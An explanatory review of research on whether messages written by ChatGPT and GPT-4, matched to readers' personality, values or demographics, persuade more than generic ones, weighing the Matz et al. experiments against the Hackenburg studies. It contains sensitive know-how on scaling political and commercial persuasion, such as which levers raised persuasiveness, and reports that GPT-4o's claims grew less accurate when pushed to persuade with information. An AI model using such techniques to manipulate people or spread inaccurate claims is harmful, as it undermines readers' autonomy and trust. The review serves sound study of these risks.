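# Do ChatGPT messages matched to a reader's personality persuade more?

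## Matching messages to personality before ChatGPT

In personalized persuasion, an advertiser, health service or political campaign learns about a reader's personality, values or motives and words its message to suit them. The idea goes back to the attitude research of the 1950s. It drew wide public attention in the 2010s as a form of microtargeting, which uses personal data to send different persuasive messages to different people. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted that microtargeting could sway voters.

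Until recently, a person had to write every version of a message matched to personality. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested whether ChatGPT could do the writing, and reported that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile persuaded more than unmatched ones. Others argue that a single good message for everyone, written by the same kind of software, persuades just as well. Much of this disagreement comes from ideas and measurements that psychologists had settled on before language models could write ads.

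### Why a matched message might work

Matz and colleagues asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, for two iPhone ads, one aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other at someone "reserved and quiet". For an outgoing reader, the first ad is a matched message because it fits one of the reader's traits, and the second is a mismatched message. A generic message is written with no information about the reader. If outgoing people respond better to the first ad than reserved people do, the difference is the matching effect.

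Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, trace the usual explanation for why matched messages would persuade more to psychologists who argued that people hold attitudes because those attitudes serve a purpose for them. On this view, a message changes someone's mind by addressing that purpose. For example, a person who volunteers to meet people will respond to a leaflet about networking, while a person who volunteers out of altruism will respond to one about the good of society.

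On this account, a matched message puts readers in a better mood, reads more easily, feels more relevant and holds attention longer. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) add that a message that clashes with what a reader wants can provoke anger, counterarguments or a low opinion of the sender, a process most earlier work neglected. A matched message may therefore persuade more than a mismatched one simply because the mismatched one put readers off.

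### Three ways to describe a reader

The Big Five is the standard description of personality. It places each person on five scales: Openness (a taste for novelty over convention), Conscientiousness (order and care), Extraversion (seeking company and stimulation), Agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and Neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Researchers usually measure these traits by questionnaire. Matz and colleagues used one in 2024 with 30 statements, which people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Neuroticism is poorly suited to tests of personality matching because a calm, reassuring message meant for emotionally stable readers also appeals to anxious ones, so it isn't a clear mismatch for them.

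Moral foundations are five concerns people use to judge right and wrong: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Researchers associate the first two with liberals and the other three with conservatives. A campaigner can therefore present climate action to liberals as justice for the poor communities that suffer most from warming, and to conservatives as loyalty to the places they love. But the division is rough, and conservatives may care similarly about both sets of concerns. If so, an appeal to Fairness is hardly mismatched to them.

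Regulatory focus describes whether a person is moved more by gaining good outcomes (promotion) or by avoiding bad ones (prevention). An exercise campaign can promise health to promotion-focused readers and protection from illness to prevention-focused ones. Matz and colleagues tested 192 people and found that the two scores were almost unrelated, so a reader can be strong on both or weak on both.

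### The two steps

Anyone who wants to match messages to personality outside a laboratory has to find out each reader's profile and write something that suits it. Software could already do the first before ChatGPT. People are unlikely to fill in a personality questionnaire before looking at an ad, but programs can estimate their answers from Facebook Likes, the wording of posts, profile pictures, card spending or phone sensors. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite a finding that a program with 300 of someone's Likes can judge their Big Five traits more accurately than their spouse can.

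The second step, writing the messages, still required people. Covering both ends of five traits takes ten ads for one product, and each new product needs another ten. People also tend to write arguments that they find convincing themselves, which is a problem when the reader has a different personality. A language model needs one line of instruction per ad, and Matz and colleagues expected it to be free of this bias. If so, the whole process could run without a human writer. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much more persuasive matching makes a message, and there was already a good deal of evidence on that.

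### The evidence from human authors

For *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five ads for a single product, each aimed at one of the Big Five personality traits, and showed them to 324 people. The product was a cell phone, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*. People rated an ad more highly the better it suited their own traits. This result concerns opinions of the ads, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

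In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) measured behaviour in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers pick an audience by personality, so the researchers used a database of millions of users' Likes and questionnaire scores to work out the average personality of the people who Liked each page. They then aimed ads at fans of the pages with the most extreme averages. For example, they treated people who Liked "Stargate" as introverted and people who Liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverted. They argued that judging personality from a single Like was crude, which would make their estimates conservative.

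The table adds up their figures for each campaign.

| Campaign | Ad | People reached | Clicked | Bought or installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (extraversion) | Matched | 1,576,505 | 0.33% | 0.015% |
| | Mismatched | 1,553,488 | 0.33% | 0.010% |
| Crossword app (openness) | Matched | 47,487 | 1.52% | 0.66% |
| | Mismatched | 36,689 | 1.11% | 0.51% |
| Puzzle game (introverted audience) | Matched | 209,480 | 0.73% | 0.37% |
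| | Company's standard ad | 324,770 | 0.56% | 0.32% |

Women who saw a beauty ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw one that didn't, with 238 purchases against 152, each out of about a million and a half people. The puzzle game experiment comes closest to testing a matched message against a generic one, and the gain there was smaller, with installs about 1.15 times as likely. But the company's standard ad was not quite neutral. It read "Ready? FIRE!" and advertised intense action, which may have put introverts off, whereas the new ad offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day.

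Marketing professor Byron Sharp and his colleagues were unimpressed by the beauty campaign. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal* sets out his objection that click rates were low by Facebook's standards and that the highest rate came from introverts who saw an ad written for extraverts. Both points are correct, and matching made no difference to clicks. The campaign's researchers replied in 2018 that the effects were robust. Their best evidence is that matched ads led to 4.6 purchases per hundred clicks, compared with 3.0 for mismatched ads. Purchases matter most to a retailer, but this result rests on only 390 sales.

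A more damaging problem is that advertising platforms don't assign ads to people at random. Their delivery software steers each ad towards the users it predicts will respond, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (American Marketing Association, 2025) demonstrated this with simulations and a real campaign, and concluded that such comparisons do not support causal claims in the way a randomized experiment does. The crossword campaign shows signs of this problem. The whole gain in installs came from people low in openness, and in that audience Facebook had shown the matched ad to 18,210 people and the mismatched ad to 8,926. Among people high in openness, where the two groups were nearly equal in size, matching did not increase installs. The campaign's researchers thought it highly unlikely that Facebook's software explained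 their results, but outsiders would find it hard to be sure, so the 2017 figures are better treated as suggestive than as a measurement of what matching does.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left the study out of their 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, partly because of those lopsided groups and partly because its millions of users would have outweighed all the other participants. The meta-analysis covered 702 randomized experiments with 206,482 people. On average, matching improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with a correlation of r = .20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a small-to-moderate effect, about twice what reviews usually find for messages fitted to a reader's age or beliefs.

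Effects varied widely around the average. They were larger when researchers matched a message to the situation rather than the person, and when they induced a motive in participants rather than measuring an existing one. Personality ads are matched to the person and rely on measured traits, so .20 is probably too high a forecast for them.

### What a matched message has to beat

The meta-analysis also found the largest effects where the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives. In their 2025 paper, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues separated the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one in an experiment on 1,101 Americans. Each participant read a liberal, conservative or politically neutral ad for a fictional charity that worked on crime and relations with the police. The researchers estimated that, compared with the neutral ad, the conservative ad lowered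 a moderately liberal reader's attitude to the charity by 1.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average), while the liberal ad raised it by 0.07. Comparing only the liberal and conservative ads would have suggested a huge benefit from matching, when nearly all of the difference was harm from the mismatched ad.

These ads stated their politics openly, and the researchers meant them to provoke. An extravert is unlikely to resent an iPhone ad for quiet people in the same way, so a mismatch presumably does less harm in ordinary advertising. The choice of comparison still matters there. A campaigner deciding whether to write separate versions needs to know how matched messages compare with generic ones, because a comparison with mismatched messages only measures how bad it would be to send people the wrong version. The gap between matched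 and generic messages should normally be smaller, because a competent writer aims a generic message at the average reader and so matches a good part of the audience.

### What the studies measure

Most experiments in this field measure perceived persuasiveness, a reader's own rating of how convincing a message is. These ratings are easy to collect and sensitive to small differences in wording, but a reader can rate a message highly without being persuaded by it. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings account for about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes.

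Attitude change, a stricter test, is the shift in a reader's view of the issue itself, measured against a control group or the reader's own earlier answer. Willingness to pay is the amount participants say they would spend or donate. Results in dollars are easy to grasp, but participants don't actually pay.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. In another of the 2025 experiments, 689 people read about volunteering at a recycling plant. One group's version mentioned some general drawbacks, while the other's mentioned drawbacks that threatened a motive important to the reader, such as social stigma for someone who volunteers to fit in with friends. On a seven-point scale, the first group's average attitude was 5.52 and the second group's was 4.23. Dividing the 1.29-point difference by the standard deviation of about 1.5 gives a d of 0.86.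 If the scores follow the usual bell shape, roughly four in five people in the first group were more favourable than the average member of the second.

The standardized coefficient, β, is usually used for traits that vary by degree. In one of the 2024 experiments, people saw an iPhone ad written for extraverts and named the price they would pay, up to $1,000. The β for extraversion was 0.26, meaning that one standard deviation more extraversion was associated with a price 0.26 standard deviations, or $33, higher, after the researchers controlled for the prices the same person gave after ads aimed at other traits. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average person and someone more outgoing than 84 in 100 people. The $33 is a difference between more and less extraverted readers of the same ad, so it doesn't show what an extravert would have offered after a good generic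 ad.

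## The case that matched messages persuade more: the 2024 experiments

Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments, numbered 1a to 4. They recruited participants through the survey site Prolific and dropped anyone who failed an attention check. GPT-3 wrote the iPhone ads, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote everything else. Both models are now several generations old. The researchers used prompts of one or two lines, such as "Write a short persuasive ad to convince a prevention-focused person to exercise more". The iPhone ad for extraverts addressed "the life of the party" and closed with "So come on, let's party!"

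The table lists all 33 effects they counted, as standardized coefficients (β). An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in 20.

| Study | People | What they judged | Significant effects (β) | Other effects (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | Pairs of iPhone ads | Openness 0.36, Conscientiousness 0.29, Extraversion 0.40 | Agreeableness −0.17 |
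| 1b | 471 | The same pairs, with or without disclosure of AI | Openness 0.16, Conscientiousness 0.20, Extraversion 0.29 | Agreeableness 0.00 |
| 2 | 192 | Pairs of sneaker ads | Openness 0.19, Extraversion 0.19 | Conscientiousness 0.08, Agreeableness 0.00 |
| | | A pair of exercise messages | | Regulatory focus 0.12 |
| | | Five climate speeches | Fairness 0.25, Authority 0.22, Loyalty 0.17, political ideology 0.22 | Care 0.06, Purity −0.04 |
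| 3a | 192 | Four iPhone ads, one at a time | Rating: Openness 0.24, Extraversion 0.35. Price: Extraversion 0.26 | Price: Openness 0.15 |
| 3b | 196 | Five climate speeches, one at a time | Political ideology: rating 0.18, donation 0.24 | |
| 3c | 320 | One iPhone ad and one climate speech | Rating: phone 0.25, speech 0.23 | Price of phone 0.04, donation 0.08 |
| 4 | 297 | A personalized ad or a generic one | Rome trip: rating 0.31, price 0.24 | Sneakers: rating 0.12, price 0.17 |

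In Study 3c, β measures how much more the reader's trait mattered for one message than for the other. In Study 4, it measures the gap between people who read a personalized ad first and those who read a generic one first.

### Choosing between messages

In Study 1a, people compared pairs of iPhone ads, one suited to people high in a trait and the other to people low in it. They marked their preference on 11-point scales that ran from one ad to the other. On Openness, Conscientiousness and Extraversion, people tended to prefer the ad that matched their level of the trait. Matz and colleagues chose this scale because someone's existing opinion of iPhones affects both ads equally and so doesn't change which one they prefer. The drawback is that a reader can strongly prefer one ad without finding either persuasive.

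The ads also differed in more than the personality they targeted. Matz and colleagues print them all in their supplement. The ad for "down-to-earth and traditional" people offers a phone "that won't break the bank", and the ad for disorganized people promotes an app instead of the phone. Some ads named the trait. One called the iPhone "perfect for extraverted, enthusiastic people like you". Participants may have picked the ad that described them, whether or not it made them want the phone.

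Study 1b repeated the test with three groups. The researchers told one group nothing about who wrote the ads, told another that GPT-3 had written them, and told the third that GPT-3 had also tailored them to different personalities. The same three traits predicted preferences, though less strongly than in Study 1a, and neither disclosure changed the effects significantly. Matz and colleagues called this initial evidence that labelling ads as AI-written may not make them less effective, and asked for replications.

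This is weak evidence. For Conscientiousness, β was 0.30 among people who didn't know that GPT-3 had written the ads and 0.13 among those who did. With about 150 people per group, that drop could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) also includes a complete loss of the effect. And since GPT-3 wrote both ads in every pair, a label that made people distrust both equally would not change their preference between them.

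Study 2 introduced new products and traits. Openness and Extraversion predicted preferences for sneaker ads too, but Conscientiousness no longer did. This may be partly because the sneaker ad for careless people was unclear. When the researchers asked 20 students before the experiments to guess which trait each ad was for, only 8 recognized that one.

That explanation doesn't work for Agreeableness, because all 20 students recognized both of its sneaker ads. Yet Agreeableness had no clear effect in any of the three studies that tested it. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people respond to persuasion of any kind, but that shouldn't hide a preference when people choose between two ads. They also suggest that the ads left out altruism and social harmony, which matter to agreeable people. This is more plausible, although one sneaker ad did promise to help its reader "spread warmth wherever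 you go".

The exercise messages, one for promotion-focused and one for prevention-focused readers, had no significant matching effect either. The supplement prints each message under the other's heading. This looks like a mistake in the table, because all 20 students had identified both messages correctly.

ChatGPT wrote five short speeches about climate action, one for each moral foundation, and participants divided 100 points among them according to how persuasive they found each one. People who put more weight on Fairness, Authority or Loyalty gave more points to the speech that appealed to that foundation. There was no clear effect of this kind for Care or Purity. The more liberal people were, the more points they gave to the Care and Fairness speeches combined.

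Even with a matching effect like this, the matched speech may not be the best one to send. The Authority speech was the least popular, averaging 13 points, while the Purity speech, which was about clean air and new jobs, averaged 26. The Authority speech scored only about 3 points higher for each standard deviation increase in concern for Authority. Most people who cared a great deal about Authority would probably still have preferred the Purity speech, so a campaign could have done better by sending that one to everybody.

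### One message at a time

Because people seldom see two versions of an ad side by side, participants in Study 3a read four iPhone ads one after another, each written for people high in a different trait. They rated each ad from 1 to 7 and named the price they would pay for the phone. The researchers analysed only Openness and Extraversion, the two traits for which matching had worked consistently so far. People who scored higher on either trait tended to give higher ratings to the ad written for it. On price, the effect of Extraversion was the $33 described earlier, while the $19 effect of Openness was not significant.

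Study 3b did the same with the climate speeches and asked how much of $100 people would donate to the politician. For each standard deviation more liberal a person was, the donation for a Care or Fairness speech rose by $2 relative to the donation for a speech aimed at conservatives. The researchers acknowledge that the Fairness and Loyalty speeches produced most of this result. Liberals rated the Care speech slightly lower than conservatives did, after adjustment for how highly each person rated the speeches in general, but the difference was not significant. The study is therefore better evidence about the Fairness and Loyalty speeches than about moral foundations in general.

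Study 3c has the strongest design of the six that compare matched messages with mismatched ones. The researchers published their plan before they collected the data, and each person read only one iPhone ad, written for extraverts or introverts, and one climate speech, on Fairness or Loyalty. The matching effects on ratings held up even though nobody could compare two versions. The researchers' one departure from the plan was to use the full seven-point political scale, which the plan had listed as an extra check. They had meant to divide participants into liberals and conservatives, but the sample leaned too far left for a sensible split.

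The effects on money were close to zero for both the phone and the donation. The confidence interval for the phone runs from roughly −$50 to $70, so Study 3c neither confirms the $33 effect from Study 3a nor rules it out. Matz and colleagues argue that spending is harder to shift than ratings, and that large differences between people can hide a small effect. The second explanation fits the donations, because liberals offered more whichever speech they read. It fits the phone less well, because Extraversion itself made little difference to the price.

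The ratings also suggest that matching helped mainly with introverts. The iPhone ads averaged 3.03 out of 7, so people on the whole disagreed that they were persuasive, and the extraverts' ad seems to have done slightly worse than the introverts' ad. The published coefficients imply that someone one standard deviation above average in Extraversion would rate the extraverts' ad only about 0.08 standard deviations higher than the introverts' ad. Someone equally far below average would rate the introverts' ad about 0.42 standard deviations higher. These estimates are rough, but if they are right, a seller could have sent everyone the introverts' ad and lost very little persuasiveness.

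### The comparison with generic ads

Only Study 4 compared matched messages with generic ones. Six to nine months after Study 3, the researchers invited earlier participants back, and 297 completed the new survey and passed its checks. Because they had already filled in a personality questionnaire, ChatGPT could write personalized ads for each of them, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers.

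Each participant saw ads targeting whichever of Openness, Conscientiousness and Extraversion was furthest from average for them. For example, someone at the 40th percentile for Openness, the 70th for Extraversion and the 15th for Conscientiousness got ads written for people low in Conscientiousness. The prompt for the Rome ads named the trait, while the prompt for the sneaker ads described it with adjectives such as "disorganized and careless". For comparison, ChatGPT also wrote five generic ads per product from a prompt that didn't mention a reader, and each participant saw one of them.

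Participants saw the personalized and generic ads in random order. Based only on the first ad each person saw, people shown a personalized Rome ad rated it 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, and offered $117 more for the trip, than people shown a generic one. When each person's two answers are compared, the personalized ad was rated 0.24 points higher (4.98 against 4.74), and people offered $58 more after seeing it, an increase of about 7%. These effects are small in standard deviations, with a Cohen's d of 0.16 for the rating and 0.19 for the price.

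The $117 figure is more striking but less certain, with a confidence interval from about $5 to $230. Comparing each person's responses to two ads removes much of the noise from differences in income and taste, although the first ad may influence the response to the second. Either way, the matched ad did measurably better than a generic ad for the trip.

Personalized ads had no clear benefit for the sneakers. They raised the price participants would pay by $5 between groups and by less than $2 within persons, on a scale up to $150, and neither difference was significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more activities to tailor than shoes do, and that matching works better for expensive purchases. But the prompts for the two products also differed in style, and everyone rated the trip first, so any of these differences could explain the result.

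Even for Rome, the personalized ads may have done better for some reason other than their fit with the reader's personality. No one in Study 4 saw an ad that ChatGPT had personalized for somebody else. If asking for a particular kind of reader makes ChatGPT write a livelier ad, that ad might beat the generic one with everybody. The printed examples make this plausible. The generic Rome ad has about 70 words and ends in three hashtags, while the three personalized ones have 94 to 121 words and more vivid detail, such as getting lost in a maze of cobbled streets. These four examples may not represent the whole set. The obvious way to test whether fit mattered would have been to show some participants an ad of the same length written for someone else.

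The choice of traits also favoured matching. The researchers left out Agreeableness because matching on it had failed earlier, and targeted the most distinctive of the three remaining traits. The profiles were several months old, which would have worked against matching only slightly, because people's new questionnaire scores correlated with their old ones at 0.88 on average.

### Adding up the results

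In Matz and colleagues' experiments, 30 of the 33 effects were in the expected direction. They report that 20 were significant, but their p-values give 21. Either number is far more than the one or two that chance would produce, so matching clearly had some effect in these experiments.

The count of 33 effects still makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 11 effects in Study 2 come from the same 192 people, and one of them, political ideology, reuses the points people gave to the Care and Fairness speeches. In Studies 3 and 4, the same person's rating and price for one ad count as two effects. The researchers also report a test (t = 8.30) as showing that the share of significant effects is higher than chance, but that figure is what a test of whether the average β, about 0.18, differs from zero would give. Such a test treats the 33 effects as independent. The total of 1,788 participants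 includes the 297 returning people in Study 4 a second time, so at most 1,491 different people took part.

Effects on ratings and preferences were also significant more often (18 of 26) than effects on money (three of seven). The researchers list their reliance on self-reports as a limitation. Everyone read a message before giving an opinion of the phone or of climate action, so the experiments don't show how much any message persuaded people. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) make a related point in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, contrasting this work with their own experiment on political messages, which measured attitude change directly in a large sample.

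The least supported claim in the paper's summary is that personalized messages had significantly more influence than "non-personalized" ones. Only four of the 33 effects compare the two, and the two significant ones both concern the Rome trip. The other 29 compare how different readers responded to messages written for particular traits. Matz and colleagues concede that they can't say directly whether matching made messages more persuasive or mismatching made them less so, and they describe Study 4 as only some evidence that matching helped.

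They nevertheless consider their estimates conservative. Their prompts gave the model only a few words about the reader, and they expected fuller profiles, better models and pictures to increase the effect. That may be right, but their own attempt at fuller profiles failed. When they gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a sentence for each instead of one coherent appeal, so they went back to a single trait. A newer model might combine the traits well, but it would probably also write a better generic ad, so the advantage of matched ads might not grow.

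Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that Jacob Teeny, one of the researchers, thinks most research has targeted only one trait at a time. He also thinks AI is, for now, more useful for choosing who sees an ad than for personalizing what it says.

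## The case that a good generic message persuades as well

Tailoring messages to readers helps only if different arguments work best for different groups. A matching effect alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, the climate speech about clean air and new jobs would probably have been the best choice even for most people who cared a lot about Authority.

Such differences between groups may be rare. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research in which political messages swayed people in broadly similar ways, whatever their demographic traits. If that is right, a strong argument adds more to the persuasiveness of a language model's message than information about the reader does. The earlier evidence is mixed, though. Hackenburg and Margetts also cite an evaluation by Tappin and colleagues,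 the most extensive at the time, in which microtargeting by demographic and political attributes beat other strategies, but only on some issues.

### GPT-4 with and without personal data

Hackenburg and Margetts tested this on 8,587 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant reported ten attributes: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4, the strongest public model when the experiment ran in July 2023, then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while the participant waited.

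Most people (64%) got an accurately targeted message, which GPT-4 wrote using one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. Another 10% got a falsely targeted message, written for attributes they didn't have, and 16% got a generic one. The remaining 10% read nothing and served as the control group. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue, so the experiment measured attitude change. It also included a personalized message of the same length written for somebody else, a comparison missing from the Rome and sneaker ads.

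The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for its position, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Accurately targeted | Falsely targeted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

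On average, generic messages were the most persuasive, followed by accurately targeted and then falsely targeted ones. Only the gap between generic and falsely targeted messages was significant (P = 0.016). The gaps between generic and accurately targeted messages (P = 0.226) and between accurately and falsely targeted ones (P = 0.152) were not. On individual issues, the generic message did significantly better than the accurately targeted one on China and NATO, and the accurately targeted message did significantly better than the falsely targeted one only on NATO. No message had much effect on support for renewable energy, possibly because it was already extremely high.

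A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two kinds of message are equally good. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the P value puts the average benefit of accurate targeting over a generic message between roughly −3.6 and 0.9 points, so the experiment is compatible with a small benefit but not a large one. The result again depends on the comparison, since accurate targeting did 1.7 points better than false targeting but 1.4 points worse than a generic message.

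Giving GPT-4 more information about readers did little to make its messages more persuasive. Each extra attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was not significant, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No attribute was more useful than any other. People aged 46 or over were more persuaded by targeted messages than younger people were, but the researchers found no such difference by gender, education, party, religion or political engagement.

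Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for the result:

- The best case for a policy may rest on the policy's own merits, whoever is reading.
- GPT-4 may have had wrong ideas about what particular demographic groups believe.
- Training on human ratings may push a model towards the most common view in each group, so that it writes to every Democrat as if they were the typical one.

Only the first explanation supports the general claim that readers respond alike. The other two describe faults that a better model might not have, and the researchers suggested treating their result as a lower bound. The NATO messages count somewhat against the second explanation, because those targeted to readers' real attributes beat those targeted to false ones by 4.7 points. The real attributes evidently helped GPT-4 write for those readers, but its targeted messages still did worse than the generic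 ones.

The instructions also differed. For targeted messages, the researchers told GPT-4 that it specialized in microtargeting and should use the reader's attributes without mentioning them. The generic prompt had no such restriction, which may have made generic messages easier to write.

### The exchange of letters

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the 2024 matching experiments, responded to the study in an October 2024 letter to *PNAS*, which had published it. They warned against treating the study as conclusive evidence that AI can't improve personalized persuasion. In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts recount two objections.

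Hackenburg and Margetts acknowledged that they may have found no clear advantage for targeted messages because GPT-4 hardly personalized them. They had asked participants what sort of person would find the message persuasive. People who read an accurately targeted message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to answer someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

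Teeny and Matz's second objection was that the study used "simple sociodemographics", while their own research used "rich psychological characteristics", so a null result was "expected". Hackenburg and Margetts found this puzzling. They replied that decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender shape people's attitudes and votes. Campaigns also hold this kind of data but seldom have personality scores. Their point about measuring attitude change directly was aimed at both the work of Simchon and colleagues and the matching experiments.

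Both positions have a weakness. Party may predict what people think about NATO, but a microtargeter needs to predict which argument will change their minds, and party may not do that. On the other side, the brief prompts in the matching experiments also contained little detail, and part of the climate evidence relied on political ideology, one of the ten attributes in Hackenburg and Margetts' study.

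The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that their result was not conclusive and expected other experiments to find an advantage. They concluded only that personalization is not guaranteed to help and may need richer data and more complex methods. Teeny and Matz called the null result expected, in effect accepting that GPT-4 had gained little from demographics. Their letter's title is about "when" rather than "if" AI can improve personalized persuasion.

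### A second test

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues expected personalization to help. In May 2024 they ran two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and methods beforehand. One asked 1,862 Americans about immigration, and the other asked 1,819 about controversial political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, and people with neutral views also received a persuasive message.

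There were two control groups and four kinds of persuasion:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographics, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn conversation in which it drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

The researchers predicted that persuasiveness would increase in that order, but the last approach was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Attitudes typically moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one.

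The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, and a later calculation put the limit at about 1.5. Argyle and colleagues argue that theories of customization usually predict effects of at least that size. But 1.5 points is large compared with the whole effect of a message, which is 2.5 to 4 points. If tailoring had made the messages a quarter more persuasive, the experiments would probably not have detected it.

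GPT-4 also seems to have used people's details mainly to change the wording, which fits Teeny and Matz's first objection. When the researchers had another model summarize each message in one sentence, the tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments. The researchers took this as a sign that the comparison was fair, since the quality of the arguments didn't vary between conditions. Argyle and colleagues caution that tailoring based on information that is harder to obtain might persuade more.

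### How much personal data adds

Detecting a small benefit takes a much larger study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

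The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which included those reasons and nine other details about the person, such as age, party, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them. In the third, a separate model chose the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies, sometimes with the person's details and sometimes without. None used personality scores.

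Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so personalization increased the effect by about 5%. No method of personalizing added more than one point. This is good evidence that personalization helps, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim that generic messages persuade equally well is slightly too strong. But the gain is small enough that both GPT-4 studies could easily have missed it.

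Other changes to the models usually made a bigger difference.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.50 |
| Choosing among draft replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing among draft replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
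| Personalization | 0.43 |

The researchers used a trend across models to estimate the gain from computing power, but found no reliable trend among commercial models alone. For those models, choosing among drafts helped barely more than personalization did. Some techniques may add less when a model is already persuasive.

The 0.43 points may also understate how much knowing the reader helps. Even without a file of personal data, a model in a conversation can respond to what the person types. The experiments therefore measured what the file added to a conversation that was already somewhat personal. A printed ad can't adjust to its reader's replies, so personal data might improve it more.

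Some models were told to align their case with the audience's core moral values, much as the climate speeches appealed to moral foundations. They persuaded significantly less than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, a result that is harder for supporters of psychological matching to explain away. The models had no questionnaire scores for the audience's values, so they may have appealed to the wrong ones, but the result still gives little support to moral appeals as a general technique.

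Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the small benefit of personalization supports theories in which people respond similarly to messages. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, likewise note that microtargeting depends on groups responding differently, though earlier research disputes that they do. But a small benefit could also mean that the models made poor use of the information they had about people.

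### Why generic arguments persuade

The 2025 experiments linked much of the variation in persuasiveness to information, measured as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per claim. Personalization had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. But the newer GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use information, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

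Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Models instructed to provide information moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

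After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. That gap disappeared when the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The limits also cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is strong evidence that the models' advantage came from how much they could write, but weaker evidence that it came from the claims in particular, because the limits cut everything else the models wrote too.

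AI had a significant lead in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. But among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Long, informative replies can persuade well even if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that making more claims may raise the chance that a person meets the ones they find most convincing. If so, a model can make up for not knowing its reader by covering many arguments at once, which a short ad has no room to do. The researchers' data can't separate this explanation from the simpler one, that each extra claim adds a little persuasion for anyone.

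Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast doubt on the role of information in persuasion. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, comparing the information prompt from the 2025 experiments with a plain instruction to persuade. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the information prompt was no more persuasive than the plain instruction.

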